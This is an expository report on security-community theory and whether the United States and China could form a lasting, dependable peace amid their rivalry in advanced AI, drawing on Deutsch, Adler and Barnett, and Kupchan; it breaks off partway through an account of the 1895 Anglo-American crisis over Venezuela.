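# Whether security communities can form between rival AI-developing powers

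## What a security community is

A security community is a group of states whose members dependably expect to settle their disputes without large-scale violence. The usual example is the United States and Canada. American troops invaded Canada in the War of 1812, and the two countries have since quarrelled over borders, fish, timber and tariffs, yet neither keeps an army to fight the other. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s with the countries around the North Atlantic in mind. The question here is whether the United States and China, a much less likely pair, could form a security community while they remain sovereign and politically different, and while companies in both countries build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

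### Deutsch's definition

Richard Van Wagenen proposed the term "security community" in the early 1950s, according to Adler and Barnett's *Security Communities* (1998). The political scientist Karl Deutsch, with Van Wagenen and six others, gave the idea its first full treatment in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They wanted to know how people in certain places and periods had eliminated war among themselves. The idea was then neglected for decades until Adler and Barnett's book revived it.

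They define a security community as "a group of people which has become integrated". According to the passage reproduced in Nathan (2004), *Security Communities and the Problem of Domestic Instability*, a population is integrated when it has a sense of community, along with institutions and practices "strong enough and widespread enough" to assure "dependable expectations of peaceful change" for a long time.

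The word "expectations" in the definition refers to what people believe will happen, so the absence of war is not enough to show that a security community exists. Two states can go fifty years without a war while constantly bracing for one. Deutsch therefore called integration "a matter of fact, not of time". If people on both sides neither fear war nor prepare for it, it hardly matters how long they took to get there. Adler and Barnett could find no better rule, though they would also look for ingrained habits of settling conflicts peacefully.

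"Dependable" is a stricter requirement than it seems. If the chance of war between two states is one per cent a year, a sensible observer will expect peace in any given year. Over thirty years, though, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, and few people would call that dependable. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the thirty-year chance drops to about 3 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure such a probability precisely, but they show why Deutsch's group added "for a long time".

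Deutsch's group defined "peaceful change" as the resolution of social problems, normally through institutions, "without resort to large-scale physical force". Borders, terms of trade and the balance of power may all still shift, but the community's members have ruled out shifting them by large-scale force. Adler and Barnett tightened this to "neither the expectation of nor the preparation for organized violence" between states. This adds a test that outsiders can check, because preparations cost money and leave traces.

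The two versions differ over small-scale force. Adler and Barnett (1996), in *Governing Anarchy*, objected that Deutsch's phrase "large-scale" was confusing, since states that periodically threaten each other make an odd sort of community. But they partly conceded the point, writing that two members might even fight a war without the researcher having to declare the community at an end, just as a town survives a murder. That may be true of a community of fifteen states, but not of a community of two, where a war between the members leaves no others to maintain it.

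The last ingredient is a sense of community, which Deutsch described as a "we feeling" made up of sympathy, trust and consideration, with governments that notice and respond to one another's needs. Adler and Barnett say that members of a community share identities and values, deal with one another directly in many fields, and are willing to give without an immediate return. They insist that members still have their own interests, compete over them and sometimes come into conflict, but no longer fear that a rival will use violence. So a race between American and Chinese companies for the best AI model would not by itself rule out a security community. The distance across the Pacific would not rule one out either, since Adler and Barnett count Australia as a member of the Western community even though it is thousands of miles from that community's core.

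### One government or several, and peace at home

Deutsch's group found security communities in two forms. In an amalgamated community, formerly independent units have merged under a common government, and Deutsch's example was the United States. In a pluralistic community, the members keep separate governments, as the United States and Canada do. Merging does not guarantee peace, since the United States had a common government when its civil war began in 1861. Sweden and Norway shared a king until 1905, but they dissolved their union without a war. They now belong to the Nordic group that Nathan lists among today's security communities.

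Deutsch called the pluralistic form "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve", as quoted in *Considering its Eurocentric origins, can the Security Communities theory be successfully applied*, a 2010 student essay by Robert Bewick in E-International Relations. A merged state needs citizens who accept common institutions and stay loyal to them, politicians and officials able to run them, and considerable movement of people between its parts. Separate states can do without most of this, but they need compatible political values and governments that can understand and respond to each other. Deutsch's group looked for laws connecting integration with peace, and found the pluralistic form more promising for ending war over large areas.

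Nobody proposes to merge the United States and China, so the rest of this report considers only the pluralistic form. Even in this form, states have weaker sovereignty. Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) places it in a "Deutschian middle ground" between anarchy and union, where states' identity is "communal but not common". Adler and Barnett distinguish loosely coupled communities, whose members expect peace from one another and practise self-restraint, from tightly coupled ones, which also build shared institutions and some form of collective security. Two rivals would find it hard to form even a loosely coupled community.

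Raimo Väyrynen, a peace researcher, made a different distinction in 2000. In an interstate security community, the members do not expect war with each other, while in a comprehensive one, people do not expect civil war inside the member states either. Nathan thinks that only the comprehensive kind deserves the name. He argues that people in a civil war are not secure and that their war tends to spread to other countries. His main example is the 1998 rebellion in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which began as an internal revolt and soon drew in nine African countries. Deutsch's wording also supports him, because it defines the community as a group of people and attributes the expectations to a population. A later article, *Domestic Instability and Security Communities*, makes the same argument and also claims that Deutsch supports it.

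The interstate kind is the one that matters for the United States and China, because the main fear is a war between them. But the two kinds are hard to separate in the case of Taiwan. The Chinese government holds that Taiwan is part of China, and would therefore call a war over the island an internal affair. The United States sells Taiwan arms and might fight for it. A Sino-American understanding that covered only wars between states, and let each side decide which wars those are, would therefore leave out the most likely war, one over Taiwan.

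### Kinds of peace that resemble it

An alliance is a promise to fight together against somebody else. It may not cover how the allies treat each other, and it can lapse when the threat that produced it ends. Nathan gives the example of Timothy Shaw, a scholar of African politics, who in 1998 described the Great Lakes region of Africa as an embryonic security community because Uganda, Rwanda and Congo were allied. That August Uganda and Rwanda moved to overthrow the Congolese government, and over the next two years they fought pitched battles against each other in Congo. States can also expect peace from each other without being allies. Sweden stayed out of NATO, the North Atlantic alliance, until 2024, but its neighbours did not therefore expect it to attack them. An alliance and a security community can also coincide. A recommendation on the website Five Books describes Deutsch's *Political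 Community and the North Atlantic Area* as a study of how democracies around the Atlantic, already allied, also grew into a community.

In a deterrent peace, each side prepares to fight the other but refrains because it fears retaliation. Many realists, who explain world politics by power and the lack of any authority above states, think peace between great powers never amounts to much more. Adler and Barnett summarize the realist view by comparing war to rain, which does not fall all the time but is always expected. In this view, deterrence and alliances hold war off for a while. One can tell a security community from a deterrent peace by imagining both sides without weapons and asking whether they would still expect peace. Canada is an easy case because it has never had a force that could hold off the United States, so its expectation of peace does not depend on its own weapons.

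Détente is a period of better relations between states that still consider each other adversaries. It can be real and useful but end within five years. An arms-control agreement is more concrete because it limits particular weapons, but it presupposes that the parties can imagine using those weapons on each other. Britain and France both have nuclear missiles, but no treaty limits what either may aim at the other, and neither government has felt the need for one. By the same reasoning, a treaty between Washington and Beijing on military AI would be good evidence that the two governments can manage their rivalry, but weak evidence that the rivalry has ended.

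### Two pairs and a region

The United States and Canada qualify as a security community, although their history is less smooth than official speeches suggest. Sean Shore's chapter in Adler and Barnett's book dates the growth of their community from 1871 to 1940. As late as 1930, American officers drew up War Plan Red, a contingency plan for a war against the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. This counts against them under a strict test of "no preparation". But a contingency plan is a weaker form of preparation than garrisons and military budgets, and the border had almost none of either.

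A better test came in January 2025, when Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, talked of making Canada the fifty-first state. Asked whether he would use military force, he said he would use economic force. The threat was hostile, but it did not involve the physical force that Deutsch's definition rules out. At the same press conference, he declined to rule out military or economic coercion over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an ally and by most accounts a fellow member of the Atlantic security community. The expectation of peace within a security community can stop being dependable, and one politician can quickly put it in doubt.

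The United States and the Soviet Union did not form a security community. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they set up a direct line between their leaders, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, ten years later, agreed to limit some of their missiles. They never fought each other directly, but each kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against the other and planned in detail how to use them. Their peace rested on deterrence, with periods of détente. Bewick's essay says that the Cold War produced one security community in the West and another in the East, but the claim about the East is wrong. Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Both countries were Soviet allies with the same political system, yet their shared ideology did not give them a dependable expectation of peaceful relations with the Soviet Union.

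Southeast Asia is a difficult case, and the most interesting one here, because several governments there are not democratic. Adler and Barnett included it in their book because scholars often name it as a possible security community in a non-democratic setting. Scholars have generally classed it as an interstate security community, since its members had largely avoided war with one another while some fought rebellions at home. Then in July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), shelled each other across their border for five days. Thailand used fighter jets, and dozens of people died. Fighting broke out again in December. Adler and Barnett's comparison with a murder in a town could still be used to defend calling the region a security community, since nine of ASEAN's eleven members stayed out of the fighting. That defense is arguable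 for the region as a whole, but it plainly fails for Thailand and Cambodia, which are the closer comparison for the United States and China because they are a pair of states.

### Unthinkable, or only very unlikely?

Writers on security communities often say war has become "unthinkable" among the members. Others require only that people think war very unlikely. The choice of definition changes which states qualify.

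*Towards a Stable Peace in the Baltic Sea Region?*, an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, defines "stable peace" strictly, reserving the term for relations in which a military solution has become unthinkable "regardless of how serious a prospective conflict may become". The Baltic region did not meet that standard. Its peace rested on trust, but parts of the old security competition continued. By contrast, *The domestic origins of no-war communities* describes a minimal version of Deutsch's idea, in which states do not fight and hold stable expectations that war between them is unlikely.

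The strict standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the absence of a thought. It may also offer false comfort, since a government that cannot imagine a war will do little to prevent one. Jennifer Mitzen, a political scientist at Ohio State University, studies claims that nuclear war, genocide or war among rivals is unthinkable. She doubts the usual assumption that keeping such events out of mind makes them less likely.

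The loose standard, by contrast, includes too much. By the mid-1970s, many informed people thought a Soviet-American war was very unlikely because it would have destroyed both countries. If a low probability of war is enough, a stable balance of terror counts as a security community, which defeats the purpose of the concept.

A workable standard lies between the two, and Nathan comes close to it in writing that members regard force against each other as "so improbable that they eschew preparations for fighting one another". War may remain thinkable, and staff colleges may still study it. But people must consider it unlikely for reasons that would outlast the fear of retaliation, and unlikely enough to affect where armies are stationed and what military budgets buy. The United States and China are still far from this standard, since each now designs much of its military with the other in mind.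 Observers could at least tell if the two countries met it, which they could not do if the standard were that war be "unthinkable".

### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace can still find it hard to stop preparing for war. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, a term that the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state takes measures to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the intentions behind them. The neighbour must allow for an attack, so it arms as well. The first state now faces an armed neighbour and feels less safe than when it started. This cycle can continue for decades even if neither side is aggressive.

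Two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still arm if they doubt each other. Suppose each ranks the outcomes in the same way: mutual restraint is worth 4, arming while the other holds back is worth 3, an arms race is worth 2, and holding back while the other arms is worth 1. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is the better choice only when 4p + (1 − p) is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p must be greater than one half. If the worst outcome is worth −8 instead of 1, because a state that falls behind might never catch up, p must be greater than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Both states still like mutual restraint best, but each now needs to be nearly certain that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

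Seen this way, a security community is a condition in which p is close to one and everybody knows it. Adler and Barnett credit Deutsch with suggesting that states can escape the dilemma this way, through contacts that change what they expect of one another and eventually what they want. They also quote Stephen Walt, a realist who was not persuaded. He wrote that family quarrels are often especially bitter and that shared identity is a "weak reed" on which to rest a forecast.

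Advanced AI fits the security dilemma well. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a power grid or shut down another country's. Outsiders can count data centres by satellite, as they do missile silos, but the count doesn't show which use the owner intends. If people in either capital believe that second place in AI could be permanent, they are in the version of the game that includes the −8 payoff.

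### The leading AI developers

The best-known American developers of advanced AI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index of model capability with 58 points, according to the testing firm's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its newest model, just ahead of two other Chinese models, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The gap was about twelve points; by comparison, the top American score had been 53 at the start of that month, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). China is behind, but close enough that neither government can treat the order as settled, and index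 scores do not measure what either army could do with the models. Forming a security community is therefore a harder problem for the United States and China than for the United States and other countries with AI industries, such as Britain, France and Canada. Those countries already belong with the United States to the Euro-Atlantic security community, which *The Building and Unraveling of Security Communities* (Troitskiy, 2013) judges the most successful to date. Despite the strains over Greenland, British ministers do not fear an American lead in AI as a prelude to invasion.

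## How a security community forms

Deutsch's group studied ten historical cases in which peoples had united or separated: the making of England in the Middle Ages, England's unions with Wales and with Scotland, Ireland's departure from the United Kingdom, the unifications of Germany, Italy and Switzerland, the American union and its civil war, the break-up of the Habsburg Empire, and the union and separation of Norway and Sweden. They then asked which conditions had accompanied success, and how far the North Atlantic countries met them.

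The ten cases are hard to apply to Washington and Beijing. All are Western, most concern mergers, and none involves two continent-sized powers with opposed political systems. The case studies behind the book also went unpublished, so other scholars had little chance to check how the group had judged each case (Barnett and Adler, 1998, *Studying security communities in theory, comparison, and history*).

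### Deutsch's conditions

States that keep separate governments have to meet only a few conditions to form a security community. Bewick, in *Considering the Possibility of Abolishing War*, takes three from Deutsch: compatible values, responsiveness and predictability.

Only values that are "relevant to political decision-making" need to be compatible. Two countries can differ deeply over religion as long as neither makes religion part of its policy towards the other. Switzerland's Catholic and Protestant cantons fought a short civil war in 1847 and shared a federal constitution a year later, though they still disagreed about religion. By the same logic, a one-party state and a democracy might have compatible values if neither tried to change the other's system and each believed the other would not try. This is a generous reading of Deutsch, who had liberal democracies in mind.

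Responsiveness is governments' ability to answer each other's needs and messages quickly, adequately and without violence. Besides good intentions, this requires working channels, officials who understand the other side, and enough freedom at home to make a concession. The American and Chinese militaries lacked responsiveness when they needed it in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister, whatever his reasons, declined a telephone call from his American counterpart.

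Predictability has a less certain place on the list, and some summaries of Deutsch leave it out. But a passage of his that Adler and Barnett quote counts "mutually successful predictions of behavior" as part of the sense of community, which supports including it in some form. Predictability cannot do much by itself. By the 1970s American and Soviet officials could predict each other fairly well, and they expected the arms race to continue.

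Deutsch also tried to measure the sense of community by comparing the growth of trade, migration, tourism, student exchanges and other traffic between countries with the growth of similar traffic inside them. If trade between two countries doubles while business within each triples, they have become relatively less important to each other, and by Deutsch's test no new community is emerging. Adler and Barnett object that he measured volume and neglected the social relations behind it. The volume of trade doesn't show whether buyers trust the sellers or merely have no alternative.

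The political scientist Michael Haas tested Deutsch's ideas statistically in 1986. He compared seven organizations in Asia and the Pacific, some successful and some not, that had aimed at something like a security community. They included ASEAN, the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, the South Pacific Forum and the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist alliance that dissolved in 1977. Of the twelve variables Haas took from Deutsch, only the compatibility of main values had a statistically significant relationship with success.

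Seven cases are very few. Suppose that four of the organizations succeeded and three failed. A variable present in four of the seven would match the successes perfectly by chance once in 35 tries, which meets the customary five per cent threshold. If it misplaced even one organization, it would miss that threshold, so the other eleven variables may well have mattered without showing up. A variable could also seem to matter only by luck, since with twelve independent variables of this kind, at least one would match perfectly by chance about 29 per cent of the time (1 − (34/35)¹²).

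Haas's units of analysis were also organizations, which can survive while their members fight. India and Pakistan both belong to the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, yet they fired missiles at each other in May 2025. Haas's result is a reason to take values seriously, but it cannot show that responsiveness and the other conditions are unimportant.

### From first contact to trust

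Adler and Barnett kept most of Deutsch's ingredients and arranged them in three tiers, in order of cause and effect. In the first tier, something gives states a reason to deal with each other more. In the second, their dealings, shaped by the power and ideas of those involved, change what they know and expect. In the third, these changes produce trust and a collective identity, which make people expect peaceful change.

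States may start to cooperate because of a common enemy, a new technology, a shift in trade or migration, an environmental problem or a new idea about how the world works. They do not need to trust each other at this stage. Ole Wæver, who wrote the book's chapter on Western Europe, argues that NATO was little more than a strategic alliance at first. The rulers who founded ASEAN and the Gulf Cooperation Council wanted, among other things, to stay in power at home. Because such different beginnings can lead to the same result, selfish motives at the start do not rule out a security community later. AI might give rival governments a reason to cooperate if both came to fear systems that neither could control, but a new technology can just as easily drive states apart.

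Power partly determines what happens next. A strong state can push or pay reluctant neighbours to cooperate. It can also attract neighbours that associate it with safety and prosperity. Adler and Barnett note that after the Cold War, the countries of Eastern Europe sought to join the West without waiting to be invited.

Ideas also matter because they determine which actions officials regard as legitimate. Deutsch found that North Atlantic countries shared liberal democracy and market economics, but he did not ask whether other values could support a security community. Adler and Barnett suggest that a shared commitment to economic development, as in Southeast Asia, might also work, and they leave open whether the values must be liberal.

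Adler and Barnett, like Deutsch, think people build trust through transactions, as they trade, travel, negotiate and set up joint organizations. Drawing on the sociologist Georg Simmel, they explain that there is nearly always a delay between giving and receiving. A firm that ships goods before the customer pays takes a risk, as does a government that scraps a missile before the other side does. If the partner keeps the bargain, each side has evidence of the other's reliability that a promise could not have given.

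International organizations can reduce the risk by monitoring agreements. They also bring the same officials together repeatedly. Early in 1990, senior officers from NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact met at a seminar in Vienna to explain their military doctrines to one another. The body that held the seminar later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and it specialized in such meetings, which Adler calls "seminar diplomacy". He and Barnett report that in nearly all their cases, officials understood themselves differently after such dialogue.

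Adler and Barnett call that change social learning. It alters what people believe is possible or desirable, and sometimes whom they count as "us". A government that finds a better way of getting what it always wanted has merely adapted. Andrew Hurrell's chapter on South America describes how Argentina and Brazil discovered that freer regional trade served the welfare and security of both. They went on to cooperate closely on nuclear technology, a field in which each had once suspected the other. Hurrell found more trust than common identity between them. This fits Adler and Barnett's view that people need some trust before they can begin to identify with each other, and that identity then deepens the trust.

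One definition of trust is "believing despite uncertainty". In the mid-1960s France withdrew from NATO's integrated command and insisted on keeping its own nuclear force. Its allies were annoyed, but they did not treat French warheads as a threat to their survival, though they would have treated Iraqi warheads as one. They could not verify French intentions any better than Iraqi ones, so they relied on their years of experience with France.

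### Phases and signs

Adler and Barnett describe three phases in the development of a security community. In the nascent phase, governments send missions to find out what cooperation might be possible, but they are not trying to create a security community. Because they do not trust each other, they ask a third party to check that everyone keeps the agreements. In the ascendant phase, contacts multiply, armed forces begin to cooperate, and officials start to describe their countries' pasts and futures as parts of one story. Monitoring becomes less important because fewer people worry about cheating. In the mature phase, people expect peace as a matter of course, and members find it hard even to think of preparing for war with each other.

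States do not move through these phases at a steady pace. Adler and Barnett pay particular attention to unsettled periods, when a crisis tests whether members will behave as they have promised. Trust grows when a quarrel that could have become military stays peaceful because both sides take it for granted that they won't use force, but a quarrel that ends in threats can erode the trust built by earlier cooperation. The same contacts and shifts of identity that create a community can also cause it to decay. Wæver thought that Western Europe was going through an unsettled period in the 1990s and that its security community might weaken. People there had long since stopped talking about their neighbours as military threats, but they had come to see disintegration as the gravest threat to their security.

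In the cases they studied, members tended to become answerable to one another for more things as relations improved, including how they treated their own citizens. This matters for states with different political systems, because a government that regards foreign criticism of its courts or prisons as interference would find such accountability hard to accept. It may be avoidable, since ASEAN's members have kept the principle of non-interference while cooperating on much else.

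The checklist below restates Adler and Barnett's signs as questions about any two states. The warnings in the last column go beyond what they wrote.

| Sign | Question to ask | Phase | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring | Does some common body check that both keep their agreements? | Nascent | Adversaries use monitoring too |
| Intelligence and weapons purchases | Do they share secrets, and buy weapons on the assumption that the other will help? | Ascendant | Allies do this while a common enemy lasts |
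| Less verification | Have inspections faded because neither side feels a need for them? | Ascendant | Inspections also stop when a treaty collapses |
| Consensual decisions | Do they settle disputes through procedures that take in both sides' interests? | Mature | The weaker side may have had no choice |
| Unfortified borders | Are the guards there to stop smugglers and migrants, or an army? | Mature | Rivals across an ocean have no border to fortify |
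| Changed military planning | Do worst-case plans leave the other side out? | Mature | Plans are secret, and staff officers plan for almost anything |
| Common definition of threat | Do both governments name the same dangers? | Mature | A shared enemy may be all they have in common |
| Language of community | Do leaders say "we" about both countries, to voters at home as well as to foreign guests? | Mature | Warm words cost nothing |
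| Merged functions | Do they pool forces, harmonize laws and let people move freely? | Mature, tightly coupled | Loosely coupled communities can do without this |

No single sign settles whether a security community exists. Adler and Barnett concede that in several of their own cases the signs suggested a community where there was none or failed to indicate one that existed. It therefore makes sense to give the most weight to signs that are hard to fake. Cancelling a class of submarine, for example, is stronger evidence than a change in speeches, because a government would not give up submarines just for appearances.

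Two states separated by an ocean have no shared border to leave unfortified, so the useful evidence is the pattern of bases, patrols and exercises each maintains near the other's coast. Repeating the questions every few years also helps, because it makes a great difference whether two states that are far apart are moving closer or drifting further away. The answers for the United States and China will depend a good deal on what they have agreed.

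### Habits and self-restraint

Adler later shifted the emphasis from shared identity to shared ways of working. In *The Spread of Security Communities* (2008), he argued that security communities expand through "communities of practice", groups of practitioners such as diplomats, officers and defence planners who learn to do the same job in the same way. He thought that ideas about peaceful change last when they become part of people's routines and expectations, and that the disposition that matters most is self-restraint. His main example is NATO in the 1990s. Officials from Central and Eastern Europe trained, planned and attended courses with NATO staff for years before their countries joined, and they picked up NATO's habits of consultation.

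Self-restraint is a more precise idea than friendship. It is visible when a state could use force with little to lose and still does not consider it, as in American dealings with Canada. Such cases are rarer between two nuclear powers because they nearly always have good reason to be afraid, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether self-restraint or fear kept the peace.

Vincent Pouliot's *The Logic of Practicality* (2008) goes further in the same direction. It draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that people act mostly from a practical sense that they cannot put into words. A driver, for example, does not deliberate about which side of the road to use. Pouliot argues that peace exists between two states when this practical sense makes negotiation the self-evident way for their security officials to settle a dispute. On this view, officials need not love the other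 country or share its values, as long as force does not come up when they discuss what to do.

For *International Security in Practice* (2010), Pouliot then interviewed dozens of officials who dealt with relations between two former enemies, NATO and Russia. He found that diplomacy had become normal between the two sides, but that they did not take it for granted. The Russians still acted as representatives of a great power, while NATO's officials expected them to behave as pupils, and each side found the other's manner slightly absurd.

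Four years later Russia seized Crimea. Pouliot had not claimed that NATO and Russia formed a security community, so the annexation does not refute him, but it does show a weakness in relying on officials' habits. The officials who had learned to talk to each other in Brussels did not make the decision to send troops. In a state where one man makes such decisions, a few hundred diplomats with those habits may have little influence.

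Still, these accounts make forming a security community look less hopeless for rivals, because two governments could build routines for handling incidents at sea or failures of AI systems long before their citizens felt any sympathy for each other.

### The charge of circularity

In Adler and Barnett's theory, trust and identity are both causes of a dependable peace and evidence that one exists. A critic can object that this is circular. For example, Americans and Canadians expect no war because they trust each other, but their undefended border is the evidence for both the trust and the expectation.

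Beyer (2005), in *A Presentation of Emanuel Adler's Concepts of Integration*, finds a related fault in Adler and Barnett's account of how the process starts. They allow the idea of a shared future to trigger it, although the process is supposed to explain how people come to hold shared ideas. She calls this a possible "tautological trap" and would accept only crises and similar pressures as triggers. This would change the theory little, because most of the triggers Adler and Barnett list, from foreign threats to new technology, already fit her rule.

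The best reply to the larger charge comes from the order of events. If trust produces peace, signs of trust should appear before the peace, and in evidence other than the peace itself. Sean Shore's study of the United States and Canada comes close to meeting this test. Britain withdrew its garrisons from most of Canada in 1871, largely to save money. With the soldiers gone, people on both sides had to revise what they believed about each other. Adler and Barnett call this demilitarization a "cognitive punch". Writers and politicians built a myth around the undefended border and began to speak of a North American identity only afterwards. Because the motive for the withdrawal was largely financial, the explanation does not assume the fellow feeling it is meant to explain. Kupchan also puts a shared identity last in his sequence of reconciliation.

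But the order of events alone can mislead. Adler and Barnett advise researchers to trace a community backwards from the established peace to its origins, and anyone who starts from a known success will find plausible steps in almost any history. The remedy is to also study states that took similar early steps but did not form a security community. The Gulf Cooperation Council is a good candidate. The six Arab monarchies that founded it in 1981 had dangerous neighbours, a common language and similar governments. Michael Barnett and Gregory Gause found that it had encouraged something like a Gulf identity, but that cooperation in one field hardly spread to others. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain closed their borders and airspace to Qatar, a fellow member, for more than three years.

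The Gulf case is evidence against any simple claim that a common identity brings trust. It also weakens the charge that the theory is circular, because it shows that researchers can find a common identity without finding trust. The order of events is a more useful finding for rivals who want to apply the theory, because they can start with practical steps, such as moving forces back, that don't require affection.

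### One core, two cores or none

Deutsch's group observed that communities usually grew around "cores of strength", meaning larger and more advanced units that others wanted to join. Adler and Barnett agree, and think a core state or coalition of states will be needed early on to lead, pay some of the costs and perhaps offer protection. They add that it must give the others a sense of purpose, which strength alone does not do. Their book compares the United States' relations with Canada and Mexico, both far weaker than it is. The difference in power did not prevent deep trust with Canada, but it repeatedly held back cooperation with Mexico. Their tentative explanation is that a strong state can act as a core only where it also has cultural affinities with the weaker one.

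The theory barely addresses the case of two strong states that each expect to be the core. Neither is likely to seek membership in a community that the other leads. The former communist countries of Eastern Europe badly wanted to join the Western community, so they accepted what Adler and Barnett call "probation", in which they had to show their commitment to Western political and economic practices. China's leaders have no such wish to join. Since 2013 Xi Jinping has promoted his own vision of world order, a "community with a shared future for mankind", which the United States has not sought to join.

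Two communities, each formed around its own core, are therefore the easiest outcome to imagine. This might make war between the cores more likely, because members of a community often define themselves against a common threat, and the opposing core would be the obvious choice. Peace within each community would then depend partly on hostility between the two.

The theory allows rivals to form a security community by acting jointly as its core. France and Germany jointly led the integration of Western Europe after 1950, five years after their third war in a lifetime ended. But they did so under American military protection and with the Soviet army a few hundred miles away, and the United States and China have no stronger power to protect them both. Argentina and Brazil are a better parallel in this respect, because they had competed for influence in South America and drew together without a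 stronger power protecting them. Neither, however, had nuclear weapons or a worldwide network of allies to worry about.

Weaver (2016) starts from balance instead. In *Black Sea Regional Dynamics*, she notes that previous research had suggested a pluralistic security community might one day arise in the region on the basis of "balanced multipolarity", in which no one of several major powers can dominate. In this argument, balance is necessary but not sufficient. The argument is appealing because a state that fears domination will not lower its guard, and where there are several powers, the weaker ones can combine against any that grows too strong.

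The argument fails as a general rule, because the United States and Canada formed a security community even though the United States could dominate Canada by any measure. It may hold for regions where several powers already fear each other. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that no security community has formed around the Black Sea, so the region cannot confirm even this narrower claim about what one requires.

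Under Deutsch's approach, either Washington or Beijing would have to lead, which the other will not accept. The argument from balance requires more than two contending powers, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could hope to win everything by getting ahead of the other. Europe or India might one day be such a power in trade or diplomacy, but neither is one yet in advanced AI, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

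## Rivals that made a lasting peace and rivals that did not

In *How Enemies Become Friends*, the political scientist Charles Kupchan compared about twenty attempts at peace, from the Iroquois Confederation of the fifteenth century to the Gulf monarchies of today. He left out America's reconciliation with Germany and Japan after 1945 because defeat and occupation had remade the losing countries. That choice suits a comparison with the United States and China, since neither is going to occupy the other.

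### From a concession to a new story

The process starts when a state has more enemies than it can manage. To end one rivalry, it gives up something that matters, such as a claim to territory, and waits for the other side's response. Kupchan calls this unilateral accommodation. If the rival answers with a concession, the two can move on to reciprocal restraint, in which each holds back power it could have used and expects the other to return favours. Officials, companies and travellers then build ties between the two societies. Finally, politicians, journalists and teachers begin to describe the other country as a friend or relative.

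In Kupchan's scheme, each government first judges the intent behind a single move by the other, then the other's general motives, then the character of its political system, and finally who its people are. Over the same four steps, their attitude changes from hope to confidence, then trust, then solidarity.

The first concession has to involve a real sacrifice, because a state planning an attack can also make concessions that give up little. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is well-meaning at 30 per cent. It thinks a well-meaning rival would leave a disputed territory 50 per cent of the time, and a predatory one only 5 per cent of the time. If the rival leaves, the chance that it is well-meaning rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or about 81 per cent. A well-meaning rival would make a friendly speech 90 per cent of the time and a predatory one 80 per cent of the time, so a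 speech alone would raise the chance only from 30 to about 33 per cent. A second, equally informative withdrawal would raise it from 81 to about 98 per cent. In the harsher version of the security dilemma, where a state that falls behind might never catch up, the government needs to be about 91 per cent sure before it holds back, so it would need to see both withdrawals.

In most of Kupchan's cases, the stronger side made the first conciliatory gesture. It could better withstand being cheated, and its rival was less likely to mistake the gesture for surrender. By this reasoning, the United States is better placed than China to begin, although American hardliners would call any president who did so weak. Leaders in the successful cases often kept early exchanges out of public view to avoid similar accusations.

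Kupchan distinguishes a rapprochement from a security community. In a rapprochement, two states stop seeing each other as threats and expect to live in peace, but they adopt no common rules, and their identities remain separate though no longer opposed. A security community adds common rules and a shared identity. A firm rapprochement might already count as a loose security community by Deutsch's test of dependable expectations. Rapprochement is certainly the more modest aim for two countries with little in common.

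### Conditions for peace

Kupchan names three conditions. In his opening chapter, which appears online as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, he calls compatible social orders and cultural commonality necessary and institutionalized restraint helpful.

Institutionalized restraint means courts, parliaments and constitutions that limit what leaders can do. Leaders who accept limits at home find it easier to accept them abroad, and foreigners can watch them argue over policy. Social orders are compatible when closer ties do not threaten the people who run either country. A landed aristocracy, for example, has reason to block free dealings with an egalitarian neighbour. Kupchan uses "culture" to mean mainly ethnicity, race and religion, and he finds that differences of language matter much less.

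Kupchan denies that peace requires democracy. Greece and Turkey have remained rivals under elected governments, while the autocratic rulers of Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the peace with Britain and France for more than thirty years after 1815. He argues that peace depends on states restraining themselves abroad, which autocrats sometimes do. Autocrats may even keep their promises for reasons similar to those of elected leaders, since a dictator who breaks his word can lose the support of the generals or party officials around him. Kupchan draws this last point from the political scientist Jessica Weeks.

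In the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt, Kupchan also argues that political reconciliation comes first and that trade deepens it only afterwards. This reverses the usual view, held by Deutsch, that commerce and travel draw states together. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest export markets in 1913 but went to war in 1914.

Several reviewers thought the theory too flexible. In Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (2012), Stacie Goddard wrote that it had so many variables that it was hard to imagine a case that would not fit. Seva Gunitsky objected that the great powers of 1815 had neither a common culture nor compatible social orders, although Kupchan counts their peace as a success. Kupchan's answer on social orders is that aristocrats governed all five countries. His position on culture is easier to attack, because he concedes that reconciliation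 can lead peoples to see each other as kin. If reconciliation can produce the common culture it requires, it is unclear how much of that culture had to exist beforehand. The Anglo-American case is the best one for examining this question.

### Britain and the United States

By 1895 Britain and Venezuela had disputed the border of British Guiana for half a century. In July the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration and declared the United States practically sovereign on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused four months later. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress for a commission to determine the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Newspapers in both countries discussed war.

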